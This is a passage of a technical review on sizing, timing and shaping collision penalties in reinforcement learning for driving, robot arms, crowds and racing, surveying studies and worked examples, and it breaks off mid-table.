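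Their practical solution is to estimate a penalty during training. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, in which the agent tracks its lowest and highest estimated state values and uses the difference between them as the penalty. If all the estimates start at zero, so does the penalty, and it grows as the agent discovers that some states are much better than others. The method adds nothing for the designer to tune, and it produced safe policies in complex simulated control tasks. In an earlier test in a small grid world with lava, agents took a short or a long safe route depending on how noisy their movements were.

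A penalty equal to the difference in values is not always large enough. In the staircase example, accurate values lie between −20 and 0, so the penalty would be at most 20, and the robot would keep passing the stairs. Because falls are rare, the penalty must exceed 100 to keep the robot away from the stairs, and the range of values is a poor measure of how rare falls are. The penalty would grow if the environment contained states from which a fall was nearly certain, since each penalty would lower the estimates for those states and widen the difference. The successful experiments are good evidence that the rule can work, but a designer should still check the failure rate it produces.

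### What the thresholds leave out

These theorems describe the best policy, not how an agent finds it. A cliff walker has the same best policy whether the penalty is 14 or a million, but the larger penalty gives a novice driver far more reason to stay parked. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrarily large penalty may cause poor exploration or numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although designers rarely know enough about the system to calculate it.

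Their proof also assumes exact values. With a neural network, an update after a crash can lower the estimates for safe states too, so raising the penalty can affect states inside the viability kernel as well as those outside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case.

The theory behind the Minmax penalty applies only to policies that eventually reach an end state, an assumption that excludes the idle policy. This is reasonable for a robot that loses 1 point per step without discounting, since it would lose an unlimited number of points by waiting forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, its discounted total loss would be only 100 points. If the robot's only route to the charger has a 10% chance of a fall, a penalty for falling above about 1,000 then makes waiting the best policy.

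Randomness creates a similar problem for the claim that larger penalties do no harm. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) defines a counterpart of the viability kernel for random systems, the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the agent whatever random outcomes occur. For a car in traffic, that set may contain little more than states in which the car is parked, unless the designer assumes limits on what other drivers will do.

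The penalty also has an upper limit if even the best driver has some chance of a crash. In the trip example, driving is better than waiting only if the chance of a crash is below 1/(1 + C). If every driving policy crashes at least once in 100,000 trips on average, a penalty above about 100,000 makes waiting the best policy, so even a perfectly trained agent would wait. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect penalties to harm optimality when no policy is certain to avoid failure.

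A designer who accepts some risk may therefore want to state the acceptable level directly, and a penalty cannot always do that. Suppose a delivery robot gains 1 point each time it takes a shortcut across a road, and a car hits it on 2% of those crossings. The designer tolerates collisions on up to 1% of deliveries. The best policy within that limit is to take the shortcut half the time, at random. But the robot scores highest by always taking the shortcut if the collision penalty C is below 50, and by never taking it if C is above 50. At exactly 50, every mixture scores the same, so the robot has no reason to choose the shortcut half the time over any other mixture.

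Massiani and colleagues give an example with the same structure and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow a certain level of risk, even though theory guarantees that a penalty exists for which one of the best policies meets the risk limit. The problem is less severe when the agent has many intermediate options, such as a range of speeds, because a slightly larger penalty can then make it slightly more careful.

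### The crash rate that a penalty implies

Even if a penalty can't set an exact limit, a designer can work out how much risk it allows. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) do this by finding a reward function's "indifference point", the crash rate at which driving and leaving the car parked have the same expected return. People make the same comparison when they decide not to drive in a snowstorm.

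If waiting is worth 0, a completed trip is worth 1 and a trip that ends in a crash is worth −C, driving and waiting score the same when the car completes C trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues assume that the crash happens halfway, so the car covers half a trip before it. The result is

distance per crash = (C + 0.5) × trip length

With C = 10 and trips of 10 km, driving has a higher expected reward than waiting as long as the car crashes less than once every 105 km. C would have to be about 100,000 for driving to have the higher expected reward only when the car crashes less than once every million kilometres.

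Knox and colleagues also propose expressing rewards in money, which gives a designer a way to choose C. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $10 to a passenger and an average crash costs $200,000, including injuries. C is then 20,000, and the reward function favours driving only if the car averages more than 200,000 km per crash. People will disagree about the cost of a crash, but the designer has to state a figure to do the calculation.

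Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate returns. The researchers compared the undiscounted returns of a car that stays parked and a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car the higher return.

This can happen when progress earns points along the way. If a trip earns 1 point spread evenly over the route, and a collision subtracts 0.3, a car that crashes halfway ends up with 0.2 points, while a parked car has none. Driving then scores better than waiting, even if the car crashes halfway through every trip.

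For the other two, the researchers compared the indifference points with the records of human drivers. They took the rate of police-reported collisions among American 16 to 17-year-olds, the age group with the most collisions per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. Even a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers would be acceptable under the strictest of the nine reward functions.

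The comparison is rough. Police reports leave out many minor collisions that a simulator would count, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, though this is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. Also, one of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, to which road safety standards do not apply.

A more important limitation is that the test compares driving with waiting, not careful driving with reckless driving. A reward function can score a crash above staying parked and still give its highest score to a car that never crashes, so a fully trained agent may still drive safely when its reward function fails the test. But failing does mean that the reward function gives a bad driver no reason to stay off the road, and that designers cannot treat a high score as evidence of acceptable safety.

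Some newer reward functions fail the same test. With Jaeger and colleagues' small collision penalty, a car that crashes halfway along the route scores about 49 out of 100 if points build up evenly, while a parked car scores about 0. In the simulator SceneFactory, a car that stays parked long enough loses more points for slowness than it would for a collision, so on those two terms it scores worse than a car that crashes immediately. These two examples don't show how common the problem is today.

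### Would realistic penalties stop learning?

If the collision penalty reflects real-world risk, an agent may correctly learn that it does not yet drive well enough, and stop moving. Knox and colleagues consider this objection to their test, and it is also why Jaeger and colleagues kept their collision penalty small. If trips are 10 km long and the required standard is a million kilometres per crash, a novice agent would have to reduce its chance of crashing to about one in 100,000 per trip before driving scored better than waiting. Such large, rare penalties would also make the learning updates very noisy.

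Knox and colleagues reply that a reward function should describe what people want from a driver, which does not change with the agent's skill. They suggest overcoming the learning problem in other ways. The designer can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin training with a small collision penalty and raise it to its realistic value as the agent improves. The small penalty is then a temporary training aid, and they recommend that researchers define such aids separately from the true reward and report the agent's score on both.

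The reply is persuasive about what the reward should measure, but Knox and colleagues suggest these remedies without testing them. Researchers have since used the first one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains comparison agents with penalties of 1 and 1,000 for leaving the safe region. For a simulated quadcopter, it starts them from a policy that can already follow a flight path, to avoid poor exploration early in training. That choice suggests the researchers expected a penalty to interfere with learning from scratch, but it does not show how much.

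The way designers choose penalties may also explain why so many are small. Knox and colleagues learned how the rewards in eight papers were designed, and in all eight cases the designers had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. A designer who works this way will tend to reject any penalty that leaves the car parked, even if it matches the risk that people would accept. The chosen penalty then reflects what the algorithm could learn from in that simulator, and it may be a poor guide to what a different algorithm needs or what would be justified on a real road.

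## What happens when experimenters vary the size of the penalty?

Designers usually tune a penalty by trial and error and publish only the value they kept. In the few studies that also report the values that failed, agents with small penalties kept having accidents, while agents with large ones learned slowly or stopped moving. The size at which a penalty becomes too large differs widely between tasks.

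### Sweeps from small to large

In a penalty sweep, the experimenter trains the same kind of agent repeatedly and changes only the penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues did this in a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent earned 1 point at the goal and lost 0.1 points per step. With probability 0.25, a random action replaced the one it had chosen, so even an agent that had learned the route could stray from it. The researchers trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes with lava penalties between 0 and 5, and averaged the results over 70 runs.

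Agents trained with small penalties learned unsafe policies that often ended in the lava, while those trained with large penalties took longer to settle on a policy. The study plots training time on a normalised scale, which shows the direction of the trade-off but not how many extra steps a larger penalty adds. Agents also lose points for waiting in this task, which may be why large penalties slowed learning without making the agents idle.

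The same researchers compared two penalties on a harder task, in which a simulated robot drives to a goal among hazards and a collision ends the episode. Over ten runs, agents with a fixed penalty of 1 earned high returns but collided often. When the agents instead calculated the penalty from their own value estimates, collisions fell sharply. Returns also fell, partly because the reward favoured heading straight for the goal.

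Large penalties stopped agents from moving in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, a study of simulated crowds. Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) used proximal policy optimisation to train virtual pedestrians to reach their goals without bumping into each other. Under the standard reward, a pedestrian earns 10 points for reaching its goal and 1 point per metre of progress. It loses points for every time step in which it touches another pedestrian, and there are twelve time steps per second.

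With 12 pedestrians crossing a circle, navigation was best at a penalty of about 0.05 per step of contact, and worse when the penalty was smaller or larger. Too small a penalty made the pedestrians worse at reaching their goals, even though a collision disrupts their own movement, which might seem reason enough to avoid one.

In a second test, 50 pedestrians walked through two crossing corridors, with penalties of up to 20. At 20, most pedestrians stood still and fewer reached their goals. They also used the least energy at this penalty, because standing takes half as much energy per second as walking at a comfortable speed, and the episodes were short. Ranking the penalties by energy use alone would therefore have made 20 look best.

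Standing still was probably not the best policy available. Under the standard reward, a stationary pedestrian loses about 1 point per step for being slower than a comfortable walking speed. Crossing a 20-metre corridor takes about 180 steps, so a pedestrian could touch others for roughly ten steps, or almost a second, before walking scored worse than standing still for the same time. The pedestrians may have settled on standing still before they could cross with so little contact, but the study did not test this explanation or state how many runs the sweep used.

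In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested a penalty that applies only after the agent exceeds a limit. Their agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid with 18 pits. It earns 100 points at the goal, loses 1 point per step, and incurs a cost of 1 to 1.5 for each pit it passes through. The limit on total cost is 2. If a trip goes over the limit, the agent loses λ points for every unit of cost on that trip, including the cost it incurred before reaching the limit. The agent's state includes its running total of cost, so its actions can depend on how close it is to the limit.

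The researchers compared fixed weights of 0, 0.001, 1, 5 and 10, with five runs of each. On the grid, 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while 0.001 gave nearly the same results as no penalty. In a simulated highway task, they named only 1 as a good choice. With larger weights, the agent behaved almost as if it must never exceed the limit on any trip. The penalty in that task was for time spent speeding in the rightmost lane, not for collisions. The rewards were also far smaller, at 0.4 for speed and 0.1 for keeping to the right, so a weight of 10 was much heavier relative to them.

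In addition to any penalty, these agents used a version of soft actor-critic to predict future cost and try to avoid actions that would break the limit. On the highway, this produced a safe but overly cautious policy even without a penalty. On the grid, the agents needed both the cost predictions and the penalty. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that designers may have to tune the penalty weight for each new environment.

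### A penalty that grows with speed

Designers sometimes fail to find a fixed penalty that works. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021) trained agents to race in a PlayStation game known for its realistic physics. The agents earned reward for progress along the track. Without a penalty for touching the walls, they did not brake for sharp curves and scraped along the wall instead. With a fixed penalty, they either ignored it or, if it was strong enough, braked fully and stood still. The researchers do not report which values they tried or how many runs they did, so a value in between might have worked.

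They solved the problem by making the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed:

penalty for each step of wall contact = 0.0005 × v²

The penalty for touching the wall at 50 metres per second is then 100 times the penalty at 5. On one track, all three training runs produced a driver faster than the best of more than 50,000 human players. Training took 56 to 73 hours and covered an average of about 950,000 simulated kilometres.

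The speed-dependent penalty probably helped because it rewards partial improvement. Under a fixed penalty, a car that brushes the wall after braking late gets the same penalty as one that hits it at full speed, so the agent gains nothing from braking unless it misses the wall. Under the squared penalty, halving the speed at impact cuts the penalty by three quarters. An untrained agent that drives slowly also loses little by touching the wall, so it has less incentive to stop exploring.

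This suits racing, where a car can brush a wall and carry on. On a road, even a slow collision with a pedestrian can be serious, and a penalty that falls to almost zero at low speed would do little to discourage it. The driving reward that multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5 avoids this by keeping a minimum penalty for slow collisions.

### Driving with no collision penalty

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) removed the collision penalty in *DriveVLM-RL*. They trained cars with soft actor-critic in CARLA, among other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In place of the penalty, they rewarded the agent for driving at a target speed, which fell when the scene looked dangerous.

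Vision-language models, which relate images to text, estimated the danger. One model compared an overhead view of the traffic with two sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a collision between two cars. When a detector found a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, a larger model also described the risk in the last few camera frames. If the estimated danger was very high, the target speed fell to zero, and the agent got the most reward by stopping. The reward also depended on staying centred in the lane, facing along the road and not swerving. The trained policy drives without the vision-language models.

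The researchers also retrained two comparison agents without a collision penalty. VLM-RL uses only fixed sentences to estimate danger, while ChatScene-PPO has a hand-written reward for smooth driving and no vision-language model. The table shows averages over three training runs on ten test routes.

| Agent | Success rate with penalty | Success rate without | Collisions per trip with penalty | Collisions per trip without |
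|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 47% | 0.60 | 0.53 |

None of the agents became clearly worse without a penalty. The vision-language reward cannot explain this on its own, because ChatScene-PPO did not have one. Collisions with vehicles still ended the training episode, so an agent that crashed lost all its later reward, which may have been enough to deter crashes. The vision-language reward may have helped more with braking. Without a penalty, DriveVLM-RL collided at an average of 0.7 km/h, compared with 4.6 km/h for VLM-RL and 3.9 km/h for ChatScene-PPO.

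The results for people outside cars were much less reassuring. During this training, an agent lost no points for hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and the episode continued. Near the end of training, DriveVLM-RL still hit at least one in 27% of episodes, compared with about 33% for the other two agents.

Changing the rest of the reward had a much larger effect than removing the penalty. One agent in the main experiment received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the same reward that left a car nearly stationary in the DriveMind study. This agent drove an average of 1.5 metres per test trip. Another agent, LORD, was penalised for scenes resembling a description of danger and drove about 4 metres. An agent that gains too little from driving can therefore still learn to stay idle when a vision-language model's judgment replaces the collision penalty.

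### Training one policy on many penalties

Reward conditioning trains a single policy on a range of penalties. At the start of each episode, every simulated driver gets random penalty weights. The policy receives these weights as inputs, along with information such as the car's speed and position, and learns to drive under each combination of weights. After training, the designer chooses the weights that produce the preferred behaviour and keeps them fixed, without retraining the policy.

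Gigaflow, a large-scale training system from 2025, combines this method with self-play, in which a policy learns by driving among copies of itself. It achieved more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting collisions and departures from the road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, set out to build a similar system for Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it on a real car.

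Their simulated drivers earn 0.25 points for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is

C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is the speed in metres per second and each driver draws C between 0 and 1. Drivers draw separate weights for hitting the road edge, running a red light and braking or turning too sharply. The researchers trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. For testing, they set every penalty weight to its maximum.

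The policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks, where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99. They scored low mainly because the cars took wrong turns, got stuck, and ran red lights and stop signs. Collisions mattered less, and the network that was better at avoiding them, of the two tested, hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did.

Larger penalties would not have fixed several of these failures. The reward contained no penalty for ignoring a stop sign, so the cars usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. At traffic lights, the agent lost points for crossing a line painted across its own lane. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the car avoided this penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane, so the penalty's size made no difference. Most of the other violations arose because CARLA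 defines running a red light differently from the training simulator.

In the Tartu training run, a single network controls drivers that each have their own reward weights, so the run also compares penalties of different sizes. Drivers with a very low weight for hitting the road edge hit it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no visible difference. This fits the theory that once a penalty is large enough to make the best policy safe, raising it further does not change that policy.

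In 49% of collisions between vehicles, at least one driver had a collision weight below 0.1. If drivers meet at random, only 19% of pairs include such a driver, so these pairs collided about four times as often as the others. The other driver's weight made little difference, presumably because even a careful driver cannot always avoid a reckless one.

### Does conditioning remove the need to choose a penalty?

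Conditioning can help an inexperienced agent get enough practice. In the earlier trip example, an agent with C fixed at 10 needed about 6,800 decisions to make the 170 trips after which driving was worthwhile. An agent that instead draws C at random between 0 and 10 before each decision needs about 560. At first it crashes on half its trips, so driving is worthwhile only when C is below 1, which happens a tenth of the time. As it improves, driving becomes worthwhile at higher values of C, and after 170 trips it is worthwhile even when C is 10.

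The example assumes that everything the agent learns at one penalty applies at all the others. The expected number of crashes over the 170 trips is still about 41. Conditioning also involves deliberately filling the training traffic with reckless drivers, which is harmless only in a simulator.

The designer no longer has to choose one penalty for all of training, but still has to choose a range. If C ranged from 5 to 10, the beginner in the example would at first have no reason to drive. The top of the range also limits how strict the reward can be. In Tartu, the largest penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is 2 points, as much as the car earns from eight waypoints, or about 400 metres of driving. Counting only these two terms, a car that crashes after more than 400 metres scores better than one that stays parked. By Knox and colleagues' test, even the strictest setting is extremely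 lenient.

A lenient reward can still produce a policy that drives carefully. The Tartu reward follows Gigaflow's, and Gigaflow's policy rarely had an incident, but it was driving among copies of itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) finds that policies trained purely by self-play adapt too closely to their training partners and do worse among other kinds of drivers. The distance Gigaflow's policy drove between incidents is therefore weak evidence of how safely it would drive among people.

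The designer also has to check what each setting does in traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one policy with ten random weights and selected an aggressive, a normal and a cautious driver from it. They used these drivers as traffic to test five other driving systems. All five scored lower among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones. The cautious drivers may have blocked the road, and a system that didn't reach its goal scored zero on that scene.

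### Why the best values differ between tasks

A penalty's size matters only relative to the other rewards, so the raw penalties from these studies cannot be compared directly. Dividing each penalty by the reward for a success makes them more comparable but does not reveal a common threshold.

| Task | Reward for one success | Largest penalty tried | Penalty ÷ reward | Result at or near the largest penalty |
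|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava grid | 1 | 5 for entering the lava | 5 | Slower learning |
| Crossing crowds | 10 | 20 per step of contact | 2 | Most agents stood still |
| Grid with pits | 100 | 10 per unit of cost, once over the limit | 0.1 | Good performance |
| Tartu traffic | 0.25 per waypoint | 2 per collision at 10 m/s | 8 | Cars drove, with few collisions |

The pedestrians stopped at a ratio of 2, while the Tartu cars kept driving at a ratio of 8. One reason is that the pedestrians lost points at every step of contact, so a single bump could incur several times the listed penalty. They also had to cross a dense crowd to earn their main reward, while a car could collect many waypoints before a collision. The Tartu policy had also trained with both low and high penalties. A ratio from one task is therefore a poor guide to another unless the designer also considers how often agents fail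 early in training, how the simulator counts a failure and how much reward an agent loses by waiting.

The studies agree that a penalty can be too small, but there is less evidence that a large one causes an idle policy. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured this effect, while Fuchs and colleagues describe it without giving numbers. Neither study established whether the agents stopped moving because driving or walking really scored worse than staying still at their skill level, or because they were no longer collecting the experience that would have corrected their estimates.

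Most of the studies also used few training runs. The lava study used 70, but Jiang and colleagues used five, Huang and colleagues used three, and the Tartu group trained each network once. If one run in five produces an idle agent, there is about a 51% chance that three runs will produce none. Small differences are also hard to interpret. DriveVLM-RL's success rate fell from 57% to 50% without the penalty, but the standard deviation between runs was 15 percentage points with the penalty and 10 without it, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

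## When should the penalty arrive, and should a crash end the episode?

A penalty's effect depends on its timing as well as its size. A driving agent can lose points when it hits something, or earlier, when it gets too close. The designer can also choose to end the episode after a crash, which can deter crashes even without an explicit penalty.

### How delay weakens a penalty

Suppose a car enters a bend too fast and hits the barrier three seconds later. If the agent makes ten decisions per second, the crash comes 30 steps after the mistake. With γ = 0.99, the value of entering the bend at that speed includes 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of the penalty. If the crash came 200 steps after the mistake, the value would include only 13%.

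The discount applies per step, not per second. If the agent makes 20 decisions per second, the same crash comes 60 steps after the mistake, and its penalty is discounted to 55% of its full value. A designer who doubles the decision rate therefore has to raise γ to about 0.995 to keep the same weight on the crash.

Delay also slows learning. When an agent keeps a table of estimates and updates each one using the estimate for the next step, each crash moves the penalty back by only one step. If the same 30 steps follow the original mistake on every trip, the car's estimate for that mistake does not change until the 31st crash.

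Proximal policy optimisation usually carries the penalty back faster. It evaluates an action using the prediction errors that follow, which are the gaps between the value estimates and what then happens. Each step of delay multiplies an error's weight by γλ, where λ is a second number between 0 and 1. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) train simulated cars with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*. With those settings, an unexpected crash has 16% of its full weight for an action 30 steps earlier and almost none for an action 200 steps earlier. The agent therefore first learns to avoid the last few actions before a crash, when it may already be too late. It learns to avoid the original mistake only as its value estimates begin to predict the crash.

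Some designers deliberately reduce the penalty for more distant crashes. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that simulates many possible futures before each move. It divides the penalty for a simulated collision by the number of steps until it happens, because a collision further ahead is less likely to actually happen. Each step lasts a quarter of a second, so a collision two seconds ahead is penalized an eighth as much as one at the next step. This is reasonable when the car can still change course, but it understates the danger once the car has left the viability kernel and can no longer avoid the crash. A separate penalty for getting too close to other vehicles encourages the planner to react earlier.

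### Penalties before impact

Penalizing the agent for getting too close to an obstacle, or for a short time to collision, shortens the delay between a mistake and its penalty. The agent can also learn from near misses, which do less harm than crashes and happen more often.

The penalty has to start early enough for the agent to act on it. The car in the earlier braking example takes four seconds and 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it must start braking at least two seconds before it would otherwise collide. If the penalty starts when the time to collision falls below four seconds, the agent has two seconds to begin braking. If it starts at 1.5 seconds, the car can no longer stop in time and can only swerve or reduce the impact speed. Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, studied these last 1.5 seconds and got better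 results from a penalty based on the likely injuries than from a fixed one.

An early penalty also applies to behaviour that never leads to a crash. Suppose a car must spend 20 steps passing a row of parked cars and loses 0.3 points per step for being close to them. It loses 6 points in total, so if the rest of the trip is worth only 5, the best policy is to stop before the parked cars and stay there.

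### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add early guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward at each step:

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose the potential is −5 close to another vehicle and 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, the agent loses 5 points when it gets close and regains them when it moves away. With γ = 0.99, it loses 4.95 points when it gets close, gains 0.05 for each further step it stays there, and gains 5 when it moves away. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero, however long it stays.

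The same cancellation happens over a whole episode, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows in a short derivation. Each state's potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

shaped return = original return + γᵀ × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

T is the number of steps. The agent's policy does not affect the first state. In a task that never ends, the term for the final state shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. In a task with episodes, the designer has to set the potential of every end state to zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states explicitly. In both cases, all policies that start from the same state gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy stays the best even if the designer is wrong about which states are dangerous.

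If a collision ends the episode, the crash state must have zero potential, like any other end state, so an agent that crashes from inside the danger zone gets its 5 points back, just as if it had driven away. A designer can prevent this by keeping the potential at −5, but that in effect raises the collision penalty by 5 points, which may change the best policy. Potential-based shaping therefore cannot make the best policy safer than it is under the original reward.

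Potential-based shaping can still change what happens during training. Wiewiora (2011) proved that an agent with such shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates already include the potential. In the example, the agent in effect starts with estimates 5 points lower for every action close to another vehicle. A move towards the vehicle then looks bad after one try, whereas an agent without shaping may have to crash first. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the choice of potential can make learning faster or slower.

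Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping based on states and actions carries this guarantee in every environment. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a well-known failure in which a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles because it gained reward for moving towards its goal but lost none for moving away. Potential-based shaping prevents this. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some steps around a loop may still earn a positive amount, but no policy can raise its total return by looping.

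Most proximity penalties lack the guarantee because they subtract the potential itself at every step rather than the change in it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws this distinction for walking robots. If the penalty is 5 points for each step close to another vehicle, an agent that stays close for ten steps loses 50 points and never gets them back. Such a penalty can make an agent refuse to pass a parked car, but it can also make keeping a safe distance the best policy where a collision penalty alone would not.

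### A robot arm that learned to keep its distance

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, compared larger collision penalties with a penalty for getting close to obstacles. A simulated robot arm had to move its hand to a goal past two upright pillars that blocked the direct route. The pillars stood in nearly the same place in every episode, drifting by up to 15 millimetres. The agent observed the position and speed of its hand and the position of the goal, but not the pillars, so it could learn about them only through the reward.

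At each step, the agent lost 0.05 points plus the distance to the goal in metres, and a further 0.2 points if its hand was inside a pillar. It gained 5 points for reaching the goal. Collisions did not stop the hand, which could pass straight through a pillar and carry on. The proximity penalty applied within 80 millimetres of a pillar's surface:

penalty per step = 1.5 × ((80 − distance in mm) / 80)²

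The agent therefore lost 1.5 points per step at the surface, about 1.15 at 10 millimetres and 0.24 at 48 millimetres. Hao trained every agent with pillars 30 millimetres in radius, then tested it with pillars of up to 55 millimetres. A test counted as a safe success if the hand reached the goal without touching a pillar.

| Reward | Closest distance to a pillar in training conditions | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 40 mm pillars | Safe success, 55 mm pillars |
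|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 plus proximity penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The results for collision penalties of 5 and 10 are averages over ten training runs, and the others are averages over 30. With the largest pillars, all 30 agents trained with the proximity penalty succeeded safely at least half the time, compared with one of the ten trained with a collision penalty of 5 and two of the ten trained with a penalty of 10.

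A collision penalty treats a path 1 millimetre from a pillar the same as one 50 millimetres away. Since every step loses points, the shorter path close to the pillar scores higher, whatever the size of the penalty. The agents probably kept a small margin because the pillars drifted, and a penalty of 10 reduced the score for an occasional touch enough to widen that margin somewhat. The proximity penalty changed the optimum to the wider path, so the result does not show that an earlier penalty would help if it left the optimum unchanged.

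The early signal may still have helped during training. In more than half of the runs with the proximity penalty, collisions had stopped for good by the first check, at 15,000 steps. Without the penalty, the median for this was 127,500 steps, and nine of the 30 agents were still colliding when training ended at 150,000.

Keeping a distance made the average path 19% longer. At the end of training, the agents with the proximity penalty also reached the goal less often, in 93.5% of trials compared with 99.0%. When Hao doubled the weight of the penalty, the hand stayed 68 millimetres from the pillars, but three of ten agents almost never reached the goal. When he halved it, the distance fell to 25 millimetres and safe success with the largest pillars fell to 52%. A proximity penalty can therefore be too large or too small, like a collision penalty.

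The agents followed the same path in every test, whatever the size of the pillars. It passed about 78 millimetres from the centre of the nearest pillar, which left 23 millimetres to spare with the largest ones. Hao also trained agents that received the pillars' positions and distances. With the largest pillars, those trained without the proximity penalty still collided in 83% of trials, compared with at most 1.2% for those trained with it. He suggests that a collision penalty of 0.2 was too small to make a detour worthwhile, but did not test this explanation.

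The comparison is strong within this task. The proximity penalty had a similar effect with two other learning algorithms, soft actor-critic and TD3, although with each, two of 20 agents failed to learn the task reliably. But Hao tested only one simulated task, in which the hand could pass through obstacles and collisions by the rest of the arm did not count. He tried no fixed penalty above 10. Varying the pillars' size during training might also have taught the agents to keep a margin, but he did not try it.

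### When a crash ends the episode

Ending the episode works as a penalty because the agent loses the return it would have earned by continuing. If V is that return and C is the explicit penalty, the crash costs C + V in total. An agent that would otherwise earn 1 point per step forever, with γ = 0.99, loses

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points

With γ = 0.999, it loses 1,000 points.

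This loss is small for a novice driver, which would soon have crashed anyway, and grows as the agent improves. If the rewards are never negative and there is no explicit penalty, a novice also never does worse by driving than by standing still, so termination alone does not make waiting the better choice.

The loss also depends on when the crash happens. Jaeger and colleagues designed a reward that gives a car up to 100 points for its route and subtracts 1 for a collision. Without discounting, a skilled agent loses up to 91 points if a crash ends the episode after a tenth of the route, but up to 6 if the crash comes with a twentieth left. Like a fixed penalty, the loss does not depend on how severe the crash is.

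Once the agent has earned its last reward, ending the episode no longer penalizes it. Jaeger and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved their agent to nuPlan, a simulator in which every episode lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. They added a small reward for every step without a major infraction, so that the agent would always lose some reward if the episode ended early.

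If the agent expects to lose points by continuing, V is negative and crashing can increase its return. With γ = 0.99, an agent that loses 1 point per step forever has a return of −100, so it gains by crashing unless the penalty is at least 100. This may explain a failure in Hao's early experiments. When collisions ended the episode, agents without the proximity penalty eventually collided in every training episode, so he let the hand pass through the pillars.

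This explanation is inferred from the reward function, and Hao did not test it. A hand 0.3 metres from its goal loses 0.35 points per step. An untrained agent that wanders at that distance for the full 100 steps loses about 22 points after discounting, while one that hits a pillar immediately loses less than 1. Reaching the goal was better than crashing, because a trained agent could get there in about ten steps and finish with about 3 points. But an agent that had not yet found the goal could lose fewer points by crashing early, and each early crash took away a chance to find it.

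A designer can avoid this trap by making the explicit crash penalty larger than the loss the agent could escape by crashing, about 22 points in this example. Another option is to replace the per-step penalty with a reward for progress, so that continuing is worth more than stopping.

### Racing without a collision penalty

In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026) relied on termination alone to discourage crashes. They trained a simulated model car to race without a map, using 170 distance measurements of the track ahead. Touching a wall ended the episode. The agent earned 5T² points per step, where T is the throttle from 0 to 1, and lost 2 points for switching the steering from one extreme to the other in a single step, which the simulator allowed but a real car cannot do.

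A car at full throttle earns 5 points per step, so with γ = 0.99 it can lose up to 500 points of reward by crashing. Training took 20 million steps and included 15,747 collisions. The researchers then trained another agent with an added 1-point penalty for a collision, and tested each agent over ten laps on the training track and on two new ones.

| Track | Average lap without the penalty | Average lap with a penalty of 1 |
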